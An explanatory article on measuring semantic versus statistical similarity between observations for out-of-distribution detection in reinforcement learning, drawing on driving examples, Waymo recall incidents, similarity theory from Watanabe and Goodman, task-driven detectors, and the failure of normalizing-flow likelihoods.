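# Measuring semantic similarity between states in reinforcement learning

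## States, observations and what a detector must tell apart

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it reward. Most agents work from observations, such as camera frames or sensor readings, and will eventually receive some that differ from anything in their training. Some of these differences strongly affect what the agent should do next while others don't affect it at all, and how large a difference looks is a poor guide to which kind it is. A measure of semantic similarity is an attempt to quantify how close two situations are in what matters for a stated task, regardless of how they look. Statistical similarity, by contrast, is closeness in measurable regularities of the input, such as pixel values, correlations or averages. Researchers have proposed several ways to derive semantic similarity from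 statistical similarity, or to avoid having to, and the resulting measures can rank the same scenes quite differently.

### The agent loop

The standard model of an agent's task is the Markov decision process (MDP), which dates back to operations research in the 1950s. It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function P, a reward function R and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. At each time step, the environment is in some state s and the agent takes an action a. The agent then receives a reward, and the environment moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). The transition function is also called the environment's dynamics. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so the state must contain everything about the past that still affects the future.

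The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. Training searches for a policy that makes the expected value of this sum as large as possible:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ sets how far ahead the agent looks. With γ = 0.99, a penalty for a collision 100 steps away counts about 37 percent as much as an immediate one, while with γ = 0.9 it counts for practically nothing.

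A textbook case is a pole hinged on top of a cart, which the agent pushes left or right to keep the pole upright. The state consists of four numbers: the angle of the pole, how fast that angle is changing, the position of the cart and its speed. If the agent gets a photograph instead of these numbers, it can see the angle and the position but neither of the speeds, so a pole swinging back up and a pole about to fall can look the same. Conversely, dimming the lamp changes every part of the photograph but none of the four numbers.

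The four numbers are the state, which is the actual situation of the environment, and the photograph is an observation, which is what the agent receives about that state. When observations leave out part of the state, the problem is called a partially observable MDP. Several frames in a row often recover what a single frame lacks, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) notes that it may take a sequence of inputs to determine the state. The distance between two observations can therefore differ from the distance between the underlying states. A researcher can read the state directly in a simulator, but has only the observations on a real road.

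### Three pairs of frames

Suppose a driving agent receives a greyscale frame of 84 by 84 pixels that shows a pedestrian on a distant crosswalk. The pedestrian is 2 pixels wide and 4 high, which is 8 of the frame's 7,056 pixels, or about 0.11 percent.

Pair 1 is this scene and the same scene slightly darker, as when a thin cloud passes. All 7,056 pixels change a little. The car should do the same thing in both, so a good measure puts the two frames close together.

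Pair 2 is the scene with the pedestrian and the same scene without the pedestrian. The frames differ in only 8 pixels, but the car has to brake in the first and can drive on in the second. A good measure puts them far apart.

In pair 3, a deer stands exactly where the pedestrian stood. Whether the two frames are similar depends on the task. If the car only has to avoid hitting things, it should brake the same way in both, so they may count as close. They are far apart if the car has to predict where the obstacle will go next or obey a law about pedestrians' right of way.

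It is hard for a detector to get both the darker frame and the missing pedestrian right, because the pair with the darker frame should come out close but differs in every pixel, while the pair with the missing pedestrian should come out far apart but differs in only eight.

### How a detector raises an alarm

The main use for such a measure is out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, flagging inputs that differ from those seen in training. The usual motivation is driving. In their survey of the field, *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) want a car to issue a warning and hand over to a human when it meets a scene unlike those in its training and cannot decide safely.

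A detector starts from normal data, which the engineer can collect for a reinforcement learning agent by running the trained agent in its training environment and recording its inputs. The engineer leaves out anomalies at this stage because, as Müller, Illium and colleagues (2022) point out in *Towards Anomaly Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, they are scarce, expensive to collect and impossible to list in full beforehand. The detector then scores each new input by how much it differs from the normal data. One simple score is the distance to the nearest recorded normal frame, which uses the similarity measure directly. Other detectors use an estimate of the input's probability, a network's error in reconstructing it, or a classifier's lack of confidence. The engineer sets a threshold, and any score above it raises an alarm.

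Suppose no one crossed the road during training, a set-up that Müller and colleagues suggest for experiments. If the measure places the darker frame far from the original, the detector will raise an alarm whenever a cloud darkens the scene. It will also miss the first pedestrian if the measure places the occupied crosswalk close to the empty one.

Researchers grade a detector by the share of anomalies it catches and the share of normal frames it wrongly flags. Suppose five normal frames score 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8, and four anomalous frames score 4, 6, 7 and 9. A detector that flags frames scoring above 5.5 catches three of the four anomalies, a true positive rate of 75 percent. It also flags one of the five normal frames (the one that scored 8), a false positive rate, or false alarm rate, of 20 percent. Catching the last anomaly requires lowering the threshold to just below 4, which raises the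 false positive rate to 40 percent.

The choice of threshold thus changes both rates, and so researchers often report a single figure that does not depend on it. This is the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold slides from one end to the other. It equals the chance that a random anomaly scores above a random normal case. Five normal frames and four anomalies make 20 pairs, and the anomaly has the higher score in 16 of them, so the AUROC is 0.80. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector 1.0. (Yang and colleagues treat the normal cases as the positives. That leaves the AUROC as it is but changes what the true and false positive rates mean, which is a trap when comparing papers.)

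The AUROC does not reflect how rare anomalies are, and would be the same if they were a hundred times as common. An hour of driving at ten frames a second yields 36,000 frames. Suppose 50 of them, five seconds' worth, show something truly new, and the detector catches 95 percent of those at a false positive rate of 1 percent. It would raise about 48 correct alarms and about 360 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in eight would be genuine. The false alarms would come in bunches, because neighbouring frames look alike, but a driver would still learn to distrust the detector. Hodge and colleagues therefore want engineers to state requirements as a false positive rate at a given true positive rate, rather than ask for "a robust OOD detector".

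Delay also matters, because a car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour covers about 28 metres each second. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark with eight detectors and nine kinds of anomaly, checks both false alarms and delay. In its first results, on a simulated lunar lander, corrupted observations were easy to detect. For changed dynamics, the strongest detector achieved its result with some loss of speed.

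### Missed warnings and needless ones

A policy returns an action for every observation, even those it should not act on, and the MDP does not require the agent to signal when it does not know what to do. Müller and colleagues expect real-world agents to normally face a mismatch between training and deployment. Their driving examples include weakened brakes, people walking on the road, a car coming the wrong way and road signs that are new to the agent. They add that an agent's own actions can make the problem worse. For example, a warehouse robot drives into a shelf that someone has moved, and the products fall off and block its path, creating a second situation it was not trained for.

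The robotaxi company Waymo has documented a failure of roughly this kind. In April 2026 its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix, once on April 11 and five times on April 19. On May 18 seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles. In its recall report for NHTSA, the US road safety regulator (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026), the company attributed the behaviour to "failing to recognize the construction zone", to giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or to both. By June 29 every driverless car had new software meant to recognise such zones better.

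It did not settle the matter. California barred the cars from its freeways from November 11 after what the state's motor vehicle department called "recurring incursions" into active construction zones (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). A further recall at the end of November covered all 4,488 vehicles, and the remedy for now is to keep them off freeways. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo counted eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9, none with a collision or an injury.

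Waymo's recall report doesn't describe how the company trained the software, so the case doesn't test any particular detector. But it resembles the missing pedestrian case, because a row of cones takes up a small part of a camera frame and a freeway with a closed lane looks very much like one with all its lanes open.

A detector also needs to be paired with a suitable response. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car on a 40-mile-an-hour road detected floodwater that it might be unable to cross, slowed down and drove on, as Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Müller and colleagues suggest responding to a detection by switching to a more cautious policy or handing over to a human.

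Handing over to a human can cause delays, as Waymo found when a power cut in December 2025 darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Its cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them in a day, but occasionally a car requested a confirmation check first. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and the delays added to the congestion. These requests were not strictly anomaly alarms, but a detector that raises alarms too readily would burden its human supervisors in the same way. Müller and colleagues also warn of alert fatigue, where people who get too many false alarms stop paying attention to any of them. They therefore ask which "small changes" a detector can safely ignore, and suggest that engineers use domain knowledge to specify them.

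### Sensory and semantic anomalies

That distinction is fairly clear for image classifiers. A classifier assigns each input from an input space X, such as all possible pictures, a label from a label space Y, the set of categories it has to tell apart. Yang and colleagues use these two spaces to define two kinds of anomaly. In a sensory anomaly, the distribution of inputs P(X) changes while the distribution of labels P(Y) stays the same. In a semantic anomaly, P(Y) changes, typically because a new class appears. For a classifier that sorts road users into pedestrians and cyclists, a pedestrian in thick fog is a sensory anomaly because "pedestrian" is still the right label, while a deer is a semantic anomaly because neither label fits.

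The two kinds of shift overlap. New classes bring new images, so a shift in P(Y) always shifts P(X) too, and a detector that responds only to appearance may catch both. One common test, described by Yang and colleagues, treats CIFAR-10 images (small photographs of animals and vehicles) as normal and SVHN images (photographs of house numbers) as anomalous. The two datasets differ in appearance as well as in category, so a high AUROC on this test is weak evidence that the detector responds to meaning. Müller and colleagues made much the same criticism of experiments with reinforcement learning agents, where the anomalies were upside-down frames, added noise or observations taken from another environment. They asked for anomalies that arise within the environment itself, such as the occasional appearance of road workers.

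Most research on classifiers aims to label the pedestrian in fog correctly and to reject the deer. Yang and colleagues make an exception for agents trained to play a game, which they think should refuse to decide in any environment that differs from the training one. Under that rule, a detector should flag the slightly darker crosswalk. The rule is reasonable for a program that will only ever play one game, but unworkable for a car, because the car would have to stop at dusk.

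A classifier's list of labels determines which anomalies are semantic. The deer is a semantic anomaly because "deer" is not on the list, and it would stop being one if somebody added the label and retrained the network. Hodge and colleagues note that reinforcement learning has no such labels.

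## Why what counts as similar depends on the task

A driving agent has no list of labels, but its task can also separate the changes that matter from those that don't. Ahmed and Courville (2019) made this argument for image recognition in *Detecting semantic anomalies*, using the example of a kitchen with a bed in the middle. A program that sorts photographs by type of room should flag the picture, because kitchens don't normally contain beds. A program that names the object in the foreground should just answer "bed". If the cooker in the background made this second program less certain, it would be relying on the object's usual surroundings, and might fail when an object appeared somewhere unusual.

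Both programs receive the same photograph, so it cannot be judged anomalous or normal from its statistics alone. Ahmed and Courville conclude that the context, meaning the task the program uses the image for, determines which factors are semantic. A detector should flag unusual values of those factors, while the program should cope with unusual values of all the others, such as camera and compression artefacts. They argue that without a stated context, OOD detection is too broad to be meaningful, because images vary in countless ways and most of that variation matters to nobody. They apply this even to density models, which estimate how probable an input is and which researchers tend to present as independent of any program that later uses the input.

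### Tests that set one dataset against another

The standard tests in 2019, such as CIFAR-10 against SVHN, were designed with little regard for context. Ahmed and Courville object that low-level statistics are often enough to tell two datasets apart, and that every dataset has quirks from how it was collected, which a detector can use instead of the content. TinyImageNet, a popular source of anomalies, contains dogs, cats, frogs and birds, which are all CIFAR-10 classes. A detector is therefore scored as correct when it flags a TinyImageNet dog as an anomaly, although "dog" is one of the classifier's labels.

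To show how easy these tests are to pass, they built a deliberately crude detector that doesn't represent objects. It fits a mixture of three bell curves to the pixel values of CIFAR-10, one colour channel at a time, and flags images whose values are improbable under that mixture.

They scored it by average precision, because the AUROC does not reflect how rare anomalies are. Precision is the share of flagged images that really are anomalous. Average precision is the mean of the precisions recorded each time the detector catches another anomaly as the threshold is lowered. In the earlier example, five normal frames scored 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8, and four anomalies scored 4, 6, 7 and 9. The precision is 1/1 at the first anomaly caught, then 2/3, 3/4 and 4/6, which averages to 0.77, or 77 on a scale of 100. Random scoring would give an average precision roughly equal to the percentage of test images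 that are anomalous.

| Images treated as anomalous | Average precision of the crude detector |
|---|---|
| TinyImageNet (objects), cropped | 96.84 |
| TinyImageNet, resized | 99.03 |
| LSUN (scenes), cropped | 58.06 |
| LSUN, resized | 99.77 |
| iSUN (scenes) | 99.21 |
| One CIFAR-10 class left out of training | 11.17 |

The crude detector is nearly perfect on four of the five standard tests. It does badly on the cropped LSUN images, most of which are patches of fairly uniform colour and texture. But Ahmed and Courville found that just measuring the strength of an image's edges gives about 87.5 on them.

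The last row of the table comes from the kind of test they recommend instead. They train a classifier on nine of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, treat the tenth as the anomaly, and repeat this for each class. All the photographs now come from the same collection, so its quirks help much less in detecting the anomalies. One test image in ten is anomalous, so random scoring would give about 10, and the crude detector does barely better.

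A proper classifier does better, though not well. The usual baseline, maximum softmax probability (MSP), flags an image when the classifier assigns a low probability to its most likely label. Its average precision was 34.92 across the ten classes, ranging from 14.13 with cars left out to 49.11 with deer left out. Cars are probably hard because the classifier is still trained on trucks and confidently labels cars as trucks. Ahmed and Courville then also trained the network to predict how far they had rotated an image. They expected this to make it rely more on properties of whole objects and less on texture. Average precision rose to 40.22, and the classifier's accuracy rose from 96.03 to 96.83 percent.

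Higher accuracy doesn't guarantee better detection, according to the paper. With part of each training image masked, accuracy rose slightly and average precision fell from 34.92 to 34.41, but a drop that small is within the spread between training runs. The results for closely related classes are more discouraging. With one of nine kinds of snake left out, MSP scored 18.62, compared with about 11 for random guessing, and the rotation task raised this only to 20.23.

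Leaving out a class doesn't remove every shortcut. Ringneck snakes are small and people usually photograph them in somebody's hand, so a detector could flag the hand and be scored as if it had detected the snake. Ahmed and Courville therefore advise leaving out each class in turn, so that no single bias determines the result.

### The ugly duckling theorem

In 1969, Satosi Watanabe published a theorem that rules out the most obvious general measure of similarity that needs no context, which is to count the properties that two things share. He named the theorem after Hans Christian Andersen's ugly duckling, because by this count a duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other.

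The proof starts with n distinct objects and every predicate that could be true or false of them, such as "is white" or "can swim". Predicates that are true of exactly the same objects count as one, so each predicate corresponds to a subset of the objects. Each object is either in the subset or out of it, so there are 2ⁿ predicates. If a predicate is true of two particular objects, its subset must contain both, but each of the other n − 2 objects can be in or out. Every pair of objects therefore shares the same number of predicates, 2ⁿ⁻².

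We can check this by hand for n = 4. Take four of the crosswalk frames: P with the pedestrian, K the same scene slightly darker, E the empty crosswalk and D with the deer. There are 16 predicates, one for each subset of the frames. Four are true of both P and K: {P, K}, {P, K, E}, {P, K, D} and {P, K, E, D}. Four are also true of both P and E: {P, E}, {P, K, E}, {P, E, D} and {P, K, E, D}. If we also count the predicates that are false of both frames, every pair still agrees on the same number, 8 of the 16.

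Differences appear only when some predicates weigh more than others. Suppose one predicate has weight 10, the other fifteen each have weight 1, and the similarity of two frames is the total weight of the predicates they share.

| Predicate with weight 10 | True of | P and K (darker) | P and E (empty) | P and D (deer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| "calls for braking" | P, K, D | 13 | 4 | 13 |
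| "shows a person" | P, K | 13 | 4 | 4 |
| "is in full daylight" | P, E, D | 4 | 13 | 13 |

The four frames alone don't determine which row of weights to use, because the choice depends on the task. A car that only has to avoid collisions needs the weights in the "calls for braking" row, while a car that has to obey a law about pedestrians needs those in the "shows a person" row. A detector that uses the daylight weights raises an alarm at every cloud and misses the pedestrian.

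In *Epistemological Relativity*, Watanabe (1986) later proved a more general theorem that also covers a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green if first examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. Until that date, every green emerald examined is also grue, so we can't decide from the observations alone which word to use for predicting the colour of the next one.

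*Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?* (2022) rejects as absurd the conclusion that all pairs resemble each other equally, and looks for an assumption to give up. One candidate is the assumption that every subset counts as a property. For example, {P, E} contains the frame with the pedestrian and the empty frame but not the frame with the deer or the darker frame, and hardly anyone would call that a natural grouping. But excluding a subset is the same as giving it a weight of zero, so the detector's designer still has to decide which subsets to exclude.

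### Similar in what respect?

Goodman (1972), in *Seven Strictures on Similarity*, made essentially the same count as Watanabe and then considered weighting properties by their importance. He thought this would not yield a fixed measure, because importance changes with context and interest. At an airport check-in, a bystander may compare suitcases by shape and colour, the pilot by weight, and the passengers by destination and owner, so they may disagree about which suitcases are most alike.

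Goodman also imagines a glass of water, a glass of colourless hydrochloric acid, and a glass of water dyed red with a drop of vegetable dye. The first two look most alike, but for someone who is thirsty, the two glasses of water are more similar.

Ordering things by a single quality, such as notes by frequency or colours by hue, may not settle how similar they are. Goodman asks whether middle C is more like the D next to it, which is closer in frequency, or the C an octave higher. Even with a reliable scale for each quality, one would still have to weigh the qualities against each other to compare whole objects. A camera frame has a brightness, a road layout and perhaps a pedestrian, so a perfect scale for brightness would leave most of the problem unsolved.

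He compares similarity to motion. "They are similar" is incomplete until one adds in what respect, just as "it moves" is incomplete until one adds relative to what. Unlike with motion, however, the addition makes the original statement superfluous, because calling two suitcases similar in weighing 20 kilograms only means that both weigh 20 kilograms. An engineer building a detector may therefore not need a similarity score if they can name and measure the property that matters.

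### How far people agree

Goodman's case seems to clash with everyday experience, since most people would agree that a lemon is more like an orange than like a hammer. Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993), in *Respects for Similarity*, review the evidence from psychology. When people rate how similar pairs of things are, their ratings agree fairly well. Researchers can turn these ratings into maps that place similar things close together. The maps are stable and help predict how people will sort things into categories.

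Medin and colleagues also note that a critic would reply that experimenters and participants find the same properties natural, so they may agree because they share weights that neither side has stated. Experimenters also tend to hold fixed whatever might change the ratings.

Similarity ratings change when experimenters vary the context. In a 1982 experiment by Lawrence Barsalou, people rated a snake and a raccoon as much more similar when he asked them to think of pets than when he gave no context. When Michelene Chi and her colleagues had people sort physics problems in 1981, novices grouped them by surface features and experts by the principle needed to solve them. A single word can change what young children treat as similar. Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones showed them an object and asked for "another one" or, using an invented noun, for "another wug". The children who heard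 the noun relied more on shape and less on size or texture.

Some similarity judgements depend on the direction of the comparison, unlike distances, which are the same in both directions. Amos Tversky found that people typically rate North Korea as more similar to China than China is to North Korea.

Medin and colleagues argue that similarity is flexible but doesn't vary at random, because the process of comparing two things itself determines which respects count. The experiments seem to support this. People share default weights to a greater extent than Goodman's argument suggests, but the defaults change with the purpose of the comparison and with expertise. An engineer who collects human ratings of driving scenes should therefore tell the raters what the ratings are for. Otherwise they will use their defaults, which may not suit decisions about when to brake.

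### Where object classes blur

One way to fix the weights is to use a list of object classes and treat everything with the same label as alike. This works as long as the classes have clear boundaries. Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021) had to deal with these boundaries when they built *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, a benchmark for finding unfamiliar objects in photographs of roads. They defined an anomaly as an object that fits none of the 19 classes in Cityscapes, a set of labelled street scenes commonly used for training. A car in a new colour is still a car, so it isn't an anomaly.

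They found two cases where this definition fails. First, the Cityscapes annotators left some regions without a class, so a network sees the objects there during training but without labels. Second, some classes have no clear boundary. A van is much like a car and a rickshaw somewhat less so, and it is unclear how different a vehicle must be to count as an "unseen class". Ahmed and Courville give the similar example of a classifier trained only on lions and tigers, which should divide its confidence evenly between them when shown a liger, a cross between the two.

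Annotators can make odd choices about what counts as an anomaly. Chan and colleagues noticed that in LostAndFound, an older dataset of objects on roads, children and bicycles were labelled as anomalies but other people were not, even though Cityscapes contains both children and bicycles. A detector that correctly treated a child as familiar would have received a lower score.

Chan and colleagues kept the anomaly task, with 100 images and 26 types of anomalous object, and added a second task. In the second task, a program has to find anything on the road ahead that the car cannot drive over, whether or not it belongs to a known class. A patch of road that just looks different from the rest counts as road. The dataset for this task has 327 images with 31 types of obstacle, including stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps. The obstacles take up about 0.12 percent of the pixels, close to the share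 of the distant pedestrian in the crosswalk frame.

The obstacle task replaces the list of labels with what the driver needs, so a van and a rickshaw become equivalent. This is still a choice about what counts as similar, and a fairly coarse one, because it treats a stuffed toy and a tree stump the same even though hitting the stump is far worse. It would also have only partly solved Waymo's trouble with construction zones, because a lane can be closed without having any obstacles in it.

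Other driving tasks group the same objects differently. The pedestrian and the deer belong to the same class for braking but to different classes for reporting an accident, because the report has to make clear whether the car hit a person. A car that does both tasks needs either two measures of similarity or one that keeps enough detail for both.

### Flagging only what hurts the task

If the task decides what matters, one can test directly whether a change makes the agent perform worse, without using classes. Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021) built a detector on this idea in *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*. Each run of the robot ends with a cost between 0 (success) and 1 (failure), and they call a new set of environments out of distribution only if the robot's expected cost there is higher than in training. Scenes darkened by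 clouds, for example, don't count as out of distribution unless they raise that expected cost. Bisimulation metrics also depend on the task, but they compare single states by their rewards and consequences.

The detector needs an estimate of the robot's expected cost. The average cost in training is too low, because training has fitted the policy to those particular environments. Farid and colleagues use PAC-Bayes theory, a branch of statistics, to add a safety margin that shrinks as the number of training environments grows. The result is an upper bound on the expected cost that holds with probability at least 1 − δ, where the engineer chooses δ.

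The robot then runs in n new environments, and the detector computes

ΔC = average cost in the new environments − √(ln(1/δ′) / 2n) − upper bound from training

The square root allows for chance error in a small sample, and δ′ is a second small probability that the engineer chooses. The detector raises an alarm if ΔC is above zero. If the new environments are no harder than the old ones, the probability of an alarm is at most δ + δ′. A mirror-image test can classify the environments as safe, with a similar limit on the probability of error. If neither test succeeds, the result is "unknown". Engineers can therefore set the tolerable rate of false alarms in advance, much as Hodge and colleagues recommend.

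Farid and colleagues tried this on a robot arm that had learned to pick up mugs in simulation. The upper bound on its failure rate from training was 0.10. With δ = 0.01 and δ′ = 0.04, the false alarm rate is at most 5 percent. After three attempts the square root is about 0.73, so the detector raises the alarm only if the observed failure rate exceeds 0.83, which means all three attempts must fail. After 100 attempts, a failure rate of about 23 percent is enough. When they replaced the mugs with bowls, the detector raised the alarm after four attempts in simulation and after three with a real arm. It did not raise it for mugs like those in training.

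Their other experiments used a drone that steers between obstacles. In one simulated test, they rearranged the obstacles in a way that barely changed the expected cost (0.02 lower). MSP, the baseline from the classifier experiments, flagged 100 percent of the test batches. MaxLogit, a related method that uses the network's raw scores, flagged 98.6 percent, while the task-driven detectors flagged 0.1 percent.

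They also flew a real drone in front of a fan. The drone's policy sees only a depth image, which does not show wind, so a detector that relies on the policy's output has no information about the wind. The task-driven detector raised the alarm at the highest wind speed, about 5 metres per second, because the drone flew closer to the obstacles. Researchers who define semantic anomalies by changed dynamics would also count a gentler breeze as an anomaly, even if the drone flew just as safely in it.

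The method has to be cautious to keep its guarantee. Ten real flights through narrower gaps were not enough to trigger an alarm (ΔC was −0.11), and in simulation it labelled many slightly harder environments "unknown", while MSP and MaxLogit flagged more of them.

Rare disasters also barely change an average. Suppose a new city adds one fatal crosswalk crash per thousand drives and changes nothing else. The expected cost rises by 0.001, and detecting that increase with the formula would take about 1.6 million drives, even if the upper bound from training were exact.

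A more basic problem for a car is that the detector learns from costs the robot has already incurred. That is acceptable when failure means a few dropped bowls, but not when it means hitting pedestrians. The detector is also slow because it needs several complete runs, whereas *OOD-RL-Bench* measures how soon a detector responds within a run. Farid and colleagues suggest using predicted costs instead, so that the robot would not have to fail first. These predictions must be based on what the robot observes before it acts, which again requires a way to tell which familiar situations the new observation resembles.

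## Pixel distance and image likelihood

The simplest way to find the familiar frame that a new one most resembles is to compare them pixel by pixel. Let x and y be two frames of n pixels, with brightness running from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Two common distances are:

L2 distance = √((x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)² + … + (xₙ − yₙ)²)

L-infinity distance = the largest of |x₁ − y₁|, |x₂ − y₂|, …, |xₙ − yₙ|

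L2 adds up the changes over the whole frame, while L-infinity depends only on the largest one. L-infinity is best known from work on manipulated observations, where it limits how much an attacker may change any pixel. The table shows both for the 7,056-pixel crosswalk frame.

| Change to the frame | Pixels changed | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole scene slightly darker | 7,056, by 0.05 each | 4.20 | 0.05 |
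| Pedestrian removed | 8, by 0.6 each | 1.70 | 0.60 |
| Pedestrian two pixels to the side | 16, by 0.6 each | 2.40 | 0.60 |
| One dead pixel | 1, by 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The L2 distance for the harmless darkening is more than twice that for the missing pedestrian, and any uniform darkening of more than about 0.02 would have a larger L2 distance than the missing pedestrian. L-infinity correctly ranks the missing pedestrian above the darkening, but it ranks the dead pixel above the missing pedestrian. Raising an alarm only when both distances are large doesn't help much, because a dead pixel on a cloudy day makes both large.

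In the third row, the pedestrian moves sideways by their own width, so eight pixels no longer show the pedestrian and eight others now do. The new frame is therefore closer in L2 distance to the empty crosswalk (1.70) than to the original frame (2.40). A detector that looks up the nearest recorded frame would match the new frame to the empty crosswalk, even though it contains a pedestrian.

### Perceptual measures

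Engineers who compress images have long needed a distance that matches human perception better than pixel distance does. The structural similarity index (SSIM), which Zhou Wang and colleagues published in 2004, compares small windows instead of single pixels. For each window, it combines comparisons of average brightness, contrast, and the pattern of light and dark. Identical windows score 1, and the frame's score is the average over all windows. Subtracting the same amount from every pixel affects only the brightness comparison, so SSIM changes little when a passing cloud darkens the scene evenly.

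On a plain road of brightness 0.7, with windows of 8 by 8 pixels, the slightly darker frame scores 0.997. Removing the pedestrian lowers the score of the window around them to 0.02, but only 99 of the 5,929 overlapping windows touch the pedestrian, so the whole frame still scores 0.984. The darker frame now correctly ranks as more similar, but only narrowly. At dusk, with a road of brightness 0.2 and a pedestrian in light clothes, the same darkening scores 0.96 and the ranking is wrong again. Using the lowest window score instead of the average would detect the missing pedestrian in both cases, but a dead black pixel in a white road marking also lowers its window's score to about 0.06.

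LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), from 2018, runs two images through a network trained to recognise objects and compares the network's internal features. It weights these features to match people's judgements of which of two distorted patches looked closer to an original. It agrees with people better than L2 or SSIM does, but those people judged appearance, not whether two states call for the same action, such as braking a car.

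Projection Regret, a detector from 2023, combines LPIPS with a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from images and can generate new ones. The diffusion model redraws each test image to look more like its training images, and the LPIPS distance between the two versions is the anomaly score. *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models for Multi-Encoder Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.993 for distinguishing CIFAR-10 from SVHN, a collection of house-number images. The AUROC falls sharply against CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs similar to CIFAR-10 but with 100 other classes, because the backgrounds in the two collections are so alike that the model redraws the unfamiliar objects convincingly.

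### Likelihood as a detector

A detector can also flag images that have a low likelihood under a generative model, without comparing pairs of frames. The model assigns every possible image x a probability density p(x), its likelihood, and training makes this density as high as possible for the training images. The density must integrate to 1 over all images, so raising it for some images lowers it for others. One would therefore expect unfamiliar images to get a low likelihood.

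In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found that a generative model can assign a higher likelihood to images unlike its training data than to images like it. They trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10 and measured likelihood in bits per dimension, roughly the number of bits per pixel value that a compression program built on the model would need. Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. New CIFAR-10 images took 3.46 bits, while SVHN images, which show house numbers, took only 2.39. Over the 3,072 values in an image, the difference adds up to about 3,300 bits, so the likelihood of a typical house number is about 2³³⁰⁰ times that of a typical CIFAR-10 photograph.

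The same happened with a model trained on pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST) and tested on handwritten digits (MNIST), and with two other types of generative model. Averaging five separately trained models made almost no difference. Images of a single flat colour got the highest likelihood, at 0.59 bits. But a model trained on SVHN correctly gave CIFAR-10 a lower likelihood than SVHN.

Nalisnick and colleagues trace this to how widely pixel values vary. SVHN has about the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 but less variation, so it "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. They could raise the likelihood of either dataset by making its images greyer. Fog has a similar effect on camera frames, so a likelihood detector on a car might well rate a foggy street as more normal than a clear one.

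### How a flow computes likelihood

Pixel spread describes which images get a high likelihood, but not what the network does to produce it. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, looked inside normalizing flows, the family of models that includes Glow. A flow turns an image x, step by step and reversibly, into a list z of equally many numbers. Training pushes these numbers towards a standard bell curve. The likelihood then follows from the change-of-variables formula:

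p(x) = p_Z(z) · |det(∂z/∂x)|

The first factor is the height of the bell curve at z. The second measures how much the flow stretches the space around x. For example, with a single pixel and the rule z = 2x, the density at x is twice the height of the bell curve at 2x. A high likelihood therefore requires the flow to stretch the space around x a lot while still mapping x near the centre of the curve.

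Most of the stretching happens in coupling layers. A coupling layer divides the pixels into two halves, often like the black and white squares of a chessboard. It leaves one half alone and changes each pixel in the other half, the masked pixels, by the rule

new value = (old value + t) · eˢ

A small network computes t and s from the unchanged half. The logarithm of the stretching factor is the sum of the s values, so training favours a large s. But a large s also magnifies (old value + t), which would push z far from the centre. A large s is therefore compatible with a z near the centre only if old value + t is almost zero, which means that −t has to be a good prediction of the masked pixel.

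Suppose a layer of the flow uses a masked pixel's neighbours to predict a brightness of 0.50, and the true value is 0.51. The layer can multiply the error of 0.01 by 100 without exceeding 1, which adds ln 100 ≈ 4.6 to the log-likelihood. If the error were 0.1, the layer could multiply it only by 10, which would add 2.3. An image's likelihood therefore largely measures how well the flow can predict its pixels from the other pixels.

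This explains why unfamiliar images get such high likelihoods. Neighbouring pixels have similar colours in nearly every photograph, so a pixel can be predicted by copying its neighbours. This works even better on a house number with large patches of one colour than on a picture of a dog. Kirichenko and colleagues examined a flow trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs of objects. Its internal predictions were about as accurate for photographs of celebrities (CelebA), which it had not been trained on, as for ImageNet itself.

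They also found a less obvious mechanism when they replaced the chessboard mask with masks that cover the top or bottom half of the image. An earlier layer encoded information about one half in the other, and the next layer decoded it. This allowed the later layers of a flow trained on clothing to predict one half of a handwritten digit from the other almost perfectly, even though training on clothing should not have taught the flow to do so.

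The same arithmetic applies to the crosswalk. If a pedestrian makes each of eight pixels ten times less probable, the log-likelihood falls by 8 × 2.3, or about 18. If softer light makes each of the 7,056 pixels 1 percent more probable, the log-likelihood rises by about 70.

### Changing what the flow learns

The flows were expressive enough to tell the datasets apart. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained one to raise the likelihood of CIFAR-10 and lower that of CelebA, it separated the two cleanly. But SVHN, which wasn't used in that training, still got about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10. Kirichenko and colleagues also proved that any bounded density can be made arbitrarily high on any finite set of other images without changing its values on a finite training set. How well a model fits its training images therefore doesn't determine which images it will treat as unfamiliar. That depends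 on the architecture and on how training proceeds.

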